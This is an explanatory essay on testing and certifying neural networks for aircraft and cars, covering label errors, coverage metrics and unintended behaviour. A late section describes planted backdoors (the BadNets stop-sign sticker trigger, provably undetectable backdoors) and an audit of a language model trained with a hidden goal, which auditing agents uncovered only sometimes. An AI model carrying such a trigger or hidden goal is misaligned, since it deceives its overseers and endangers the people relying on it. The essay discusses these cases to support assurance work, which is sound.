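Experts can remove the false failures with little work by rechecking the hundred or so disagreements, but this won't find images that the network and the label get wrong in the same way. Such images are likely if the same annotators, following the same instructions, also labelled the training data. If the network has learned to repeat 10 of the 100 labelling mistakes, all 10 count as passes, and its true error rate is at least 0.1%, ten times the limit.

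Someone would have to recheck the images on which the network and the label agree, which is nearly all of them. With one box per image and the four-minute procedure from the pedestrian study, 10,000 images would take about 635 hours. The new labels would also have to be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 images, and the error rates of the relabelled datasets are far higher.

### A second sensor

Labels made from lidar data can misplace a moving car, even though lidar measures distance directly and so should locate a car more accurately than a person looking at a photograph. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. The label gives the car's position at one instant, but the laser may have hit the car earlier or later in the scan.

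*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated how each vehicle was moving and shifted its annotated box to match. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. The errors grew with speed and affected vehicles close to the sensor as much as distant ones.

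In the sequences the researchers chose from Argoverse 2 for their fast traffic, the label error along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres. The SMIRK pedestrian brake must locate a pedestrian to within 0.5 metres. If that limit applied to these cars, and the label errors were normally distributed around zero, a detector that located every car perfectly would fail on about 27% of them. The problem is smaller for pedestrians because a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during a scan.

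The real errors are biased. Boxes in the Argoverse 2 dataset tend to be ahead of the vehicle, and those in the MAN TruckScenes dataset tend to be behind it. A network trained on boxes that are too far forward can learn to place its own boxes too far forward, and it would score higher for doing so on a test with labels from the same source.

### Simulators

A simulator places every object in the scene, so it can label an image without anyone looking at it. In their 2018 review, Borg and colleagues recommended simulated test cases for cars with neural networks. Generating labelled images this way also takes little computing power. Dmitriev and colleagues produced about 30 labelled images of airport signs per minute on an ordinary laptop processor.

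Their labels still contained mistakes. When the network did worse than expected on the test images, they found that errors in the simulator's set-up had slightly misplaced some of the boxes. Even an accurate label can be unsuitable for a test. The simulator can label a pedestrian standing behind a van even if no pixel shows the person, so the engineers need a rule for how much of a person must be visible before a missed detection counts as a failure.

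A correct label for a simulated image also doesn't show that the network would do as well on a photograph. Dmitriev and colleagues hand-labelled 50 real frames from taxiing videos, but reported only a combined precision above 99% for the real and synthetic test images. If they tested 150 synthetic images with the 50 real ones, and each image had one sign, an error rate of almost 4% on the real images would fit that result. They later used the real frames for further training, so those frames can't serve as an independent test of the retrained network.

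For signs in poor visibility, Dmitriev and colleagues accepted either a correct detection or no detection. This is reasonable for conditions outside the requirements, but a network that never detected anything would pass all of those tests.

### Comparing outputs without knowing the answer

Metamorphic testing replaces the right answer for one image with a rule about how the outputs for two related images should compare, such as an invariant from a partial specification. Take the rule that adding light rain must not remove a detected car:

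1. Run the network on a photograph and record every car it detects.
2. Add light rain to the photograph with image-editing software.
3. Run the network on the rainy version.
4. Check that each recorded car still has a matching box. If one has disappeared, the network has broken the rule.

Nobody has to label the photograph. If the car is still clearly visible in the rain, a broken rule means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Someone has to justify the claim that the car is still clearly visible, because even light rain can hide a distant car. Experiments on human eyesight by Hu and colleagues provide visibility limits for frost, blur and other changes.

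The 2018 tool DeepTest applied changes such as rain, fog and blur to the camera images of three networks that steer a car, and found thousands of steering errors. *AutoMT* (2025) lists DeepTest among earlier methods that depend on a small set of handwritten rules. *AutoMT* uses language models to derive rules from traffic law and to check which test cases each rule fits. This saves work, but a badly derived rule would produce wrong verdicts.

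As with other invariants, a network can pass by making the same error both times. If it misses a car in the original photograph, step 1 records nothing for the later steps to check.

In differential testing, testers give the same image to several networks and investigate any disagreement. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, compared three networks on each of five datasets and found thousands of inputs that at least one network got wrong. The method can't detect errors that all the networks share. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 1% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of images. If they fail on the same images, both are wrong on 1%, and they may never disagree.

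Penquitt and colleagues' results on KITTI suggest that shared errors can be common. They scored detectors by average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections. Three detectors of different designs, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored between 65 and 79 against those labels but only about 27 against the new ones. All three had apparently learned to ignore objects that the original annotators left out, so comparing the detectors with each other would reveal few of those omissions. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes its object classes from text, scored higher against the new labels (39) than against the original ones (29).

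A network trained on different data is therefore a better comparison, but it produces many more disagreements to review. When Penquitt and colleagues checked every Grounding DINO detection that was missing from the KITTI labels, they caught nearly all the label errors, but only 1.8% of those detections revealed a real error.

### Vision-language models as labellers and judges

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can do some labelling tasks very well. Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026), in *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, asked several models to identify a vehicle's make, model and generation from a few images and give its factory dimensions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 98.1% correctly. The vehicle lengths it gave differed from the human labels by 0.26 metres on average, compared with 0.30 metres for a simple method that was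 given the type of vehicle and assumed a typical size. Some of the differences came from errors in the human labels, especially when another object partly hid the vehicle. Once a model is more accurate than the human labels, comparing the two no longer measures the model's accuracy.

Models can also check existing labels. Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz tested this in *AutoVDC* (2025) by planting errors in about 30% of a set of KITTI labels. A detector picked out suspicious labels and a vision-language model judged them. GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes it was given but only 59% of the badly placed boxes. A smaller Llama model that the researchers trained for the task caught 97% and 90%. With that model, the whole system found 92% of the planted errors, and 94% of the errors it reported were real.

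Those figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the correct labels. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 labels were wrong, it would flag 92 of the errors and about 250 correct labels. Checking those 340 or so labels is far less work than checking all 10,000, but it would leave eight wrong labels in a test that allows one failure.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Vasa and colleagues left out heavily hidden objects, which are among the hardest to label. Penquitt and colleagues tested automatic methods on real label errors, and the best found 44% to 62% of them, depending on the dataset. None of these methods used a vision-language model as judge. Newer models will probably do better than GPT-4.1, but knowing when to trust them is still hard. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested models on clean and damaged images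 and found that none was consistently both accurate and reliable in its stated confidence. A developer who sends only low-confidence labels to a person for review would miss some of the wrong ones.

Labelling the training and test images with the same model brings back the problem of shared errors. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) trains detectors entirely on labels produced by vision-language models. If one of those models also labelled the test images, a detector that had learned its mistakes would pass the test on images where both were wrong. The test labels need to come from a different source, and someone has to check a sample of the images on which the two sources agree.

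## What code coverage measures when the behaviour is in the weights

A tester who knows the correct answer for every test still has to decide when to stop testing. For conventional software, DO-178C bases that decision partly on three increasingly strict measures of structural coverage.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. For the horn, a reading of 300 feet with the gear up followed by one of 600 feet is enough, although the horn never sounds. Decision coverage requires every true-or-false expression to come out both true and false. The horn's last line, which switches on the warning when the count reaches three, is such an expression, so the tester also needs three low readings in a row. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also applies to the conditions inside a decision, which are the individual comparisons and flags it combines. Each condition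 must be both true and false during the tests, and the tests must show that it can change the decision on its own.

DO-178C requires statement coverage at Level C and adds decision coverage at Level B and MC/DC at Level A. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D.

Suppose a new version of the horn should sound when the gear is not locked (A) and the aircraft is either below 500 feet (B) or has its flaps set for landing (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four of the eight possible combinations are enough for MC/DC:

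| Test | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFF and TFT only in C. The decision changes within each pair. If the programmer had typed "and" in place of "or", TTF would fail. Decision coverage could miss that mistake, because a tester could achieve it with only TTT and FFF, and the faulty code gives the right result for both.

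Coverage reveals missing tests and code that no requirement explains, such as the forgotten maintenance branch. If the tester had forgotten about flaps, the report would show that C was never true in any test.

### Full coverage from a single input

The inference code for the six-weight network has a loop over the layers, a multiplication, a check for the last layer, and a comparison with zero for each ReLU. For a descent from 500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute, the loop runs twice and ends, so its condition has been both true and false. The check for the last layer is false the first time and true the second. The first neuron's sum is positive and passes through, while the second neuron's sum is −0.5 and becomes zero, so the comparison with zero has also been both true and false. Each of these decisions contains only one condition, which makes MC/DC the same as decision coverage. This one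 input therefore achieves 100% MC/DC, the measure for Level A. If the final comparison with 0.6 counts as part of the code, the tester needs a second input.

The same happens in a larger network. An ACAS Xu network runs the ReLU comparison 300 times for a single input, and coverage is complete if at least one neuron is active and at least one is inactive.

This satisfies the coverage objective but provides almost no evidence about the horn's behaviour. The six-weight network also had 100% coverage before its training step, when the same descent produced no warning. Random weights would usually give the same coverage. The coverage report still has some value, since it would expose a maintenance branch that somebody had left in the inference program. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) notes that the code holds no information about how the network makes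 its decisions.

The result also depends on programming style. A programmer could write out the ACAS Xu network without loops, giving each neuron its own comparison. The program would compute the same outputs, but it would have 300 ReLU decisions instead of one, and the tests would have to switch every neuron on and off.

A stricter requirement to test all 10⁹⁰ or so combinations of active and inactive neurons could not be met in practice. A computer running a million tests per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10²⁴. Nobody knows how many of the combinations can occur, so the tester couldn't calculate a meaningful coverage percentage either.

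Nor would complete coverage of the combinations be enough. The six-weight network has two neurons, and for an aircraft above the ground only three combinations are possible. Three tests cover them all:

- 500 feet, descending at 300 feet per minute: second neuron active, horn silent;
- 500 feet, descending at 1,500 feet per minute: first neuron active, horn sounds;
- 800 feet, descending at 1,200 feet per minute: both active, horn sounds.

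An expert might well accept all three results. But level flight at 10,000 feet causes a false alarm, even though it activates the same single neuron as the first test.

### Counting neurons

Researchers have looked for measures between one input and 10⁹⁰. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced the tool for comparing several networks, proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. It compared this with line coverage of the code on ten random inputs and found neuron coverage a much better measure of how thorough the testing was. Several refinements followed. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, give definitions of the main ones, from which it is easy to count the targets in one ACAS Xu network:

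| Measure | What some test must achieve | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The neuron's value exceeds a threshold | 300 |
| Multi-section coverage | The value falls in each of *k* equal sections of the range seen in training | 300,000 if *k* is 1,000 |
| Boundary coverage | The value falls below that range, and in another test above it | 600 |
| Strong activation coverage | The value falls above that range | 300 |
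| Top-*k* coverage | The neuron is among the *k* most active in its layer | 300 |
| Sign-sign coverage | A change in one neuron accompanies a change in a neuron of the next layer | 12,500 between hidden layers |

The last of these is the counterpart of MC/DC. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is +1 if ReLU leaves its weighted sum unchanged and −1 if ReLU turns the sum into zero. Two tests *x*₁ and *x*₂ cover the pair made up of neuron *i* in one layer and neuron *j* in the next if:

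- the sign of *i* differs between *x*₁ and *x*₂;
- every other neuron in the same layer as *i* has the same sign in both tests;
- the sign of *j* differs between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

Sun and colleagues also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones, and define three variants. In value-sign coverage, for example, a change in the value of *i* that the tester considers significant makes *j* change sign, while no neuron in the layer before *j* changes sign.

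Sun and colleagues regard sign-sign coverage as evidence that *i* independently affects *j*. It is weaker evidence than MC/DC provides, because a neuron that stays active can still take a very different value, while a Boolean condition that stays true has not changed. In the six-weight network, the horn's comparison with 0.6 can serve as *j*. Between a descent from 500 feet at 300 feet per minute and one from 1,000 feet at 1,000 feet per minute, the first neuron goes from inactive to active, the second stays active, and the horn goes from silent to sounding. The two tests therefore cover the pair of the first neuron and the horn. Yet the first neuron contributes only 0.06 of the second test's output of 0.86. The horn would have sounded without it, because the second neuron's value rose from 0.7 to 1.0.

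Boundary coverage does better on this network. In the two labelled examples, at 300 and 1,500 feet per minute, the second neuron's value ranges from 0 to 0.7. A test that pushes it above 0.75 with the first neuron inactive makes the horn sound for an aircraft that is high or descending slowly, and a tester who knows the right answer will see the false alarm. The lower boundary is less useful because both neurons have a minimum of 0 in training and a ReLU cannot output less than 0, so half the targets cannot be met.

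Usman and colleagues measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on three neural networks. LeNet-1 reads handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from an 8-by-16-pixel image.

| Coverage | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
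| Multi-section, 10 sections | 95.0% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Multi-section, 1,000 sections | 60.2% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundary | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 24.7% | 27.6% |

The same 10,000 images give ResNet20 a neuron coverage of 100% or 14%, depending on a threshold that no requirement determines. With the threshold at zero, the tests cover every neuron even though the network misclassifies 31% of the images. Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% coverage on LeNet-1 with only two inputs, and then found many failures.

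The figure for TinyTaxiNet is more informative, because nearly a third of its neurons never became active in 7,386 tests. Either the tests lack some kind of runway image, or those neurons do nothing in the conditions the network is meant for. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could remove neurons that the tests never cover. This is the nearest equivalent to deleting an unused branch of code, but the developer would first need to show that no permitted input activates those neurons.

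### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

Early support for these measures came from experiments in which adding adversarial images to a test set raised coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, objected that adding images of any kind tends to raise coverage. In their experiment on a ResNet-20 network, 5,000 ordinary images achieved 58.5% multi-section coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

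Li, Ma and colleagues, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), had already suggested another explanation for the early successes. In a short, preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural images were sparse. They concluded that the search for adversarial images had probably found the errors, with little help from coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cite an experiment consistent with this, in which a coverage-driven method was less effective than methods that simply follow the gradient of the loss.

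Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried raising coverage deliberately. They added a term to two standard attack algorithms that rewards a more even spread of activity across neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in all. They then compared each suite's neuron coverage with three other properties:

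| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, because an image may have to be strange to activate a normally inactive neuron. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to judge a set of ordinary photographs, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider the measure useless.

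Chen and colleagues came closer to that second use. For nine combinations of network and dataset, they built test sets of equal size by mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions, with 500 sets for each attack method and size. Multi-section coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) with the share of adversarial inputs in only one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron measures, with at least a moderate correlation in five combinations. When the sets contained only natural inputs, no measure reached a moderate correlation with the share of errors for any network.

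Sign-sign coverage takes too long to compute for the larger study, so a separate test used one image classifier, VGG-16, with one attack method and 200 test sets of 1,000 images. The correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial images in each set was −0.54.

The figure of −0.54 is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, here of the 200 sets by sign-sign coverage and by share of adversarial images. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A tester who chose the set with higher coverage from a pair would therefore usually get the one with fewer adversarial images. With 200 sets, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the result comes from one network and one attack, and correlations for the other measures varied greatly between networks, from −0.65 to 0.81 for strong activation coverage.

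A negative correlation also doesn't prove that a measure is worthless. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that in conventional software a single test that triggers a bug covers less than a large suite that triggers none. Adversarial images may resemble one another inside the network more than ordinary images do, in which case low coverage would be the correct result for a set full of them. But the correlation does contradict the assumption on which the measures were promoted, that a set with higher coverage is better at revealing errors.

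For conventional software too, a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, cited by Chen and colleagues, found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the effectiveness of test suites of the same size. The case for MC/DC in aviation depends less on this correlation than on what engineers can do when coverage is incomplete. They can trace an unexercised condition to a particular line of code that needs a requirement, a test or deletion. In a neural network, a tester can search for an image that activates an uncovered neuron, but no requirement states what that neuron should do, so testers need other methods to find behaviour that the requirements don't call for.

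### Measuring whole layers

Yan, Chen and colleagues later rewrote their 2020 study as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* and came to a more favourable view of neuron measures. They report that the measures rise with the number of different classes in a test set. The measures also rise with the share of errors when a set contains only a tenth of the classes, but not when it contains all of them. They are therefore of some use in generating varied tests, but they add little when judging a finished test set, because anyone with the labels can count the classes directly.

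*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) describes a coverage measure designed to avoid treating all neurons alike. It selects the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, sorts their values into clusters, and counts how many combinations of clusters the tests reach. Yan and colleagues included this measure in their study and found that it followed the same pattern as the simpler neuron measures.

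Surprise coverage records how far the network's internal values for each test differ from those for the training data, and divides the scale of differences into sections for the tests to cover. Chen and colleagues found that one version correlated with the share of adversarial images at 0.91 for a digit reader and 0.71 for ResNet-20. But the tester has to choose the top of the scale. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to cut off the highest tenth of the differences, the correlations fell to 0.08 and −0.86. A developer would struggle to defend this choice, because it affects the results so much and has no basis in a requirement.

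The most thorough reply to the critics came from Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They accept that the existing measures correlate poorly with the quality of tests, and blame the assumption that each neuron is a separate unit of computation, like a statement. Neurons in a layer vary together, and an "inactive" neuron can still influence the result (when the threshold is above zero, for instance). Their alternative, NLC, treats the layer as the unit. For a layer with *m* neurons, it uses the covariances, which measure how far each pair of neurons varies together over the tests:

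NLC of the layer = (1/*m*²) × the sum of |covariance| over all pairs, including each neuron with itself.

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. Tests that produce more varied activity score higher, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold. Across nine networks, Yuan and colleagues found that NLC tracked both the diversity of a test suite and its ability to reveal errors. When they used NLC to guide changes to test inputs, they also found more errors, of more kinds, with more natural-looking inputs.

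Kim and colleagues accept the experiment on guiding changes as sound but argue that NLC isn't a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set has the lower score. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would reduce the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, and 100 if they come last, because they are ignored. On real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found differences of up to 10.4% between the highest and lowest scores. The last layer also contributed at least 89% of the total in every network they tested, so the total contains little of the layer-by-layer information that NLC was meant to capture.

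A more basic problem for certification is that NLC has no maximum, so a developer can't report that the tests have reached 95% of it, and no score shows that testing is complete.

Kim and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets by how good they should be, then checked which measures reproduced the ranking. They ranked an ordinary test set above one whose images had adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of set on 101 versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary images detected 44 of the faulty versions and the altered images detected 46, a small difference but the opposite of the assumed ranking. Diversity is equally hard to rank. By one published measure, 40 well-chosen images represent the full variety of a 10,000-image test set.

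The analogy with code remains popular. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) starts from the idea that tests are more likely to find a problem if they cover more statements, and that neuron activity should therefore indicate whether the inputs have passed through all possible cases. In the six-weight network, three tests passed through every possible combination of active neurons, but the false alarm at 10,000 feet remained. Kim and colleagues recommend judging new measures by the faults they help to expose, using real faults where possible, but nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks.

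## Showing that the network does nothing it was not asked to do

In conventional software, every line that the tests never ran needs an explanation. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possibilities: a missing requirement, a missing test, unnecessary code, or code meant for a different configuration. Once developers have removed or justified all the unexplained code, the remaining code has a known purpose. This is the usual argument that the software contains no unintended functionality, meaning behaviour that no requirement calls for.

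Leftover code is risky partly because it often goes untested. NASA notes that missions typically don't verify unnecessary software, since they only have to verify their own requirements. ISO/IEC (2010) also warns about code that runs by accident even though developers believe it never can.

DO-178C has three terms for such code. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that "extraneous code" was new in the 2011 edition and covers any code or data that is there by mistake, whether or not it can run. Dead code is the part of it that can't run. Deactivated code is there on purpose. The horn's maintenance branch could be any of these:

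| Type | Example in the horn | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous | A forgotten branch mutes the horn when a maintenance switch is on | Removes it |
| Dead (also extraneous) | The branch remains, but the aircraft no longer has the switch, so it can never run | Removes it |
| Deactivated | A requirement calls for a muted mode in ground tests, and a lock keeps it off in flight | Keeps it, and verifies the lock |

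Developers may leave extraneous code in the source files only if they show that none of it reaches the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases. They have to plan for deactivated code from the start and design the mechanism that keeps it from running.

This argument is about the parts of a program and doesn't establish that every output is correct. A line of code that is required can still contain a formula that fails at one altitude. But a reviewer can ask what each part is for and delete it if there is no answer.

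### Why there is nothing to delete

The six-weight network's false alarm in level flight at 10,000 feet is obviously unintended behaviour. The second neuron causes it. The neuron's value is 20 in that condition, and the horn sounds when the network's output exceeds 0.6.

Deleting that neuron would remove the false alarm, but it would also remove the warning at 800 feet with a descent rate of 1,200 feet per minute, which an expert might well want. At 800 feet, the first neuron contributes 0.306 and the second 0.32, and neither is enough alone. Reducing the second neuron's output weight doesn't help, because the weight must stay above 0.735 to keep the warning at 800 feet but be 0.03 or less to prevent the one at 10,000 feet. Since the same neuron contributes to both warnings, an engineer has to change several weights together, usually by retraining.

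The rule on extraneous code also covers data, so weights that a wrong label has shifted would arguably count as extraneous. But training combines the effects of all the examples in the same weights, so nobody can remove one label's effect by deleting a weight.

### Backgrounds, darkness and stickers

Networks can acquire unintended behaviour from ordinary training data. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training images but isn't what the engineers meant it to recognise. If most of the cows in a collection stand on grass, grass becomes evidence for "cow", and an ordinary test set won't reveal this reliance if its cows also stand on grass. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured dependence on backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* by separating objects from their backgrounds in photographs and recombining them. When the backgrounds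 were chosen to mislead, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of images whose objects they could otherwise recognise. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

A network also produces an output for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and no requirement or example determines what that output will be. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA, give figures for small networks that estimate an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. The figures are average squared errors, combined over the two outputs:

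| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The square root of these figures gives the typical error, which is almost seven times larger at night for the network trained on morning images. The network still returns a position and a heading in the same format as its good estimates. Under the FAA's domain-based definition, these night-time outputs are unintended behaviour only if night lies outside the operational design domain. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the results at night are still much worse than in the other three.

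An attacker can also plant unintended behaviour. A network with a backdoor gives an answer of the attacker's choosing when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled them as speed-limit signs and added them to a training set. The resulting network read more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, but did about as well on ordinary signs as a network trained without the altered pictures. No requirement mentions the sticker, so a tester working from the requirements has no reason to try it.

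### Proving a property and proving there is nothing else

Two different claims can sound like "the network has no unintended behaviour". One is that a stated property *P* holds for every input *x* in the domain:

P(x, f(x)) is true for every x.

Engineers can sometimes prove this. Suppose *P* requires the six-weight network to warn whenever the aircraft is at or below 500 feet and descending at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. The first neuron's output is then at least 1.075 × 1.5 − 0.975 × 0.5 = 1.125, and the second's can't be negative. The network's output is therefore at least 0.6 × 1.125 = 0.675, above the threshold. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, and solvers do the same for larger networks, such as those for ACAS Xu.

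The proof does not cover the false alarm at 10,000 feet. An engineer who thinks of that case can add a second property, that the horn stays silent above 2,500 feet, and a solver will refute it at once. A retrained network might satisfy both properties and still sound the horn in level flight at 1,000 feet, and the solver cannot check for that error until someone thinks of it and writes a third property.

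The other claim is that the network does nothing beyond its requirements:

f(x) belongs to A(x) for every x,

where A(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for that input. This has the same mathematical form as the first claim, and a solver could in principle check it, but only if somebody has defined A(x) for every input. That is a complete specification, which nobody has for a pedestrian detector. With a partial specification, the engineer has to allow every output wherever the requirements give no answer, and unintended behaviour in those places passes the check.

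Conventional software largely avoids this problem because reviewers can account for the code piece by piece without listing the right output for every input. Reviewers cannot do this for a network, so the missing specification matters much more.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Without a complete specification, engineers can still search for particular kinds of unintended behaviour. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study in the same FAA programme, cites work that used solvers to check small digit and traffic-sign classifiers for the effects of poisoned training data. Such a proof can rule out triggers that engineers have defined, such as patches up to a certain size.

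Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, some planted triggers are undetectable by any efficient test. A developer who buys a trained network from an untrusted supplier therefore can't establish by testing alone that it has no trigger. That claim has to rest on control over the training data and process. The result concerns a skilled attacker and doesn't imply that accidental shortcuts are equally hard to find.

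Paul and colleagues considered this kind of attack in 2023. Their argument includes the premise that the training data contain no malicious inputs, because tests on the finished component may not reveal them. They dropped this premise when they applied the argument to a Level D battery monitor, because they regard training data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements, whose quality developers don't usually have to review at that level. Dropping it is consistent with DO-178C, but leaves planted triggers unaddressed at the level where regulators are starting to approve networks.

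Most measured detection rates for hidden behaviour come from experiments in which researchers planted the behaviour. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an AI agent that investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when a supervising agent pooled the findings of several investigations. Newer agents may do better, but this agent could question the model in conversation, which isn't possible with a runway detector.

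For networks that process camera images, the alternative is to catch bad outputs during operation. But when Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors in 2026, the monitors together missed about half of the errors.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence at these rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a network has a hidden behaviour, and a search would find it 42% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to

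(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 6%.

It stays at 10% for a trigger that the search can't detect. The 42% also applies to one planted goal, and nobody knows the rate for behaviours that no experimenter has thought to plant.

### The Overarching Properties

A developer who can't show that extra behaviour is absent can try to show that it is harmless. The Overarching Properties, which grew out of workshops sponsored by the FAA, allow this. They are a short set of general properties that could serve as an alternative to detailed objectives like those of DO-178C. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the definitions, which amount to the following:

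- **Intent:** the recorded intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations demand.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to that record under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

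Innocuity is more permissive than the rule on extraneous code. If the horn's program contained a forgotten routine that counted landings and did nothing with the total, the developer would have to remove it under DO-178C, but could keep it under the Overarching Properties by showing that it couldn't affect the warning. Daw and Holloway explain that applicants have to propose their own objectives for showing this and argue that meeting them is enough.

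The definition of innocuity still refers to parts of the implementation, which nobody can pick out in a network. In 2023 Paul and colleagues got around this with a proof by contradiction:

1. The component's safety assessment identifies every failure mode that could have an unacceptable impact.
2. The requirements mitigate all of those failure modes.
3. The component meets its requirements.
4. If some part of the network had an unacceptable impact, that impact would be on the list and already mitigated, which is a contradiction.

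They call this an ad-hoc solution because they have no way to identify the parts. The logic is valid, but the argument depends mostly on its first premise, which requires someone to know every dangerous thing the network might do. That is close to what the argument was supposed to establish. For the battery monitor, the proposed evidence was a reviewer's confirmation that the list was complete.

Their 2026 report applies the approach to a harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed Level A, although Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at Levels A or B. Three cameras feed three networks, and a flight management system combines their estimates. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. They also recognise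 that a network may misjudge an ordinary image and that nothing inside the component can detect the error. They therefore changed the second premise to let equipment downstream of the network provide the mitigation.

That change improves the argument more than the footnote suggests. Nobody can list every cause of a wrong estimate, but there are only two effects to consider, because the component gives either no usable estimate or a misleading one. A list of effects can be complete even if nobody has thought of causes such as night, an odd shadow or a planted trigger. The argument then depends on whether the rest of the aircraft can cope with any misleading estimate, whatever caused it.

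The example requirements don't show that it can. One requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. It doesn't define how far apart estimates must be to disagree, and it isn't triggered if two networks agree on the same wrong position. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and a trigger in shared training data could affect all three networks. In the version with no human supervisor, an announcement also doesn't steer the aircraft. Another requires developers to vary the training images in all "known non-adversarial" ways, which leaves out unknown variations and deliberate attacks. Paul and colleagues present these requirements as illustrations and list detecting network failures during operation as an open problem.

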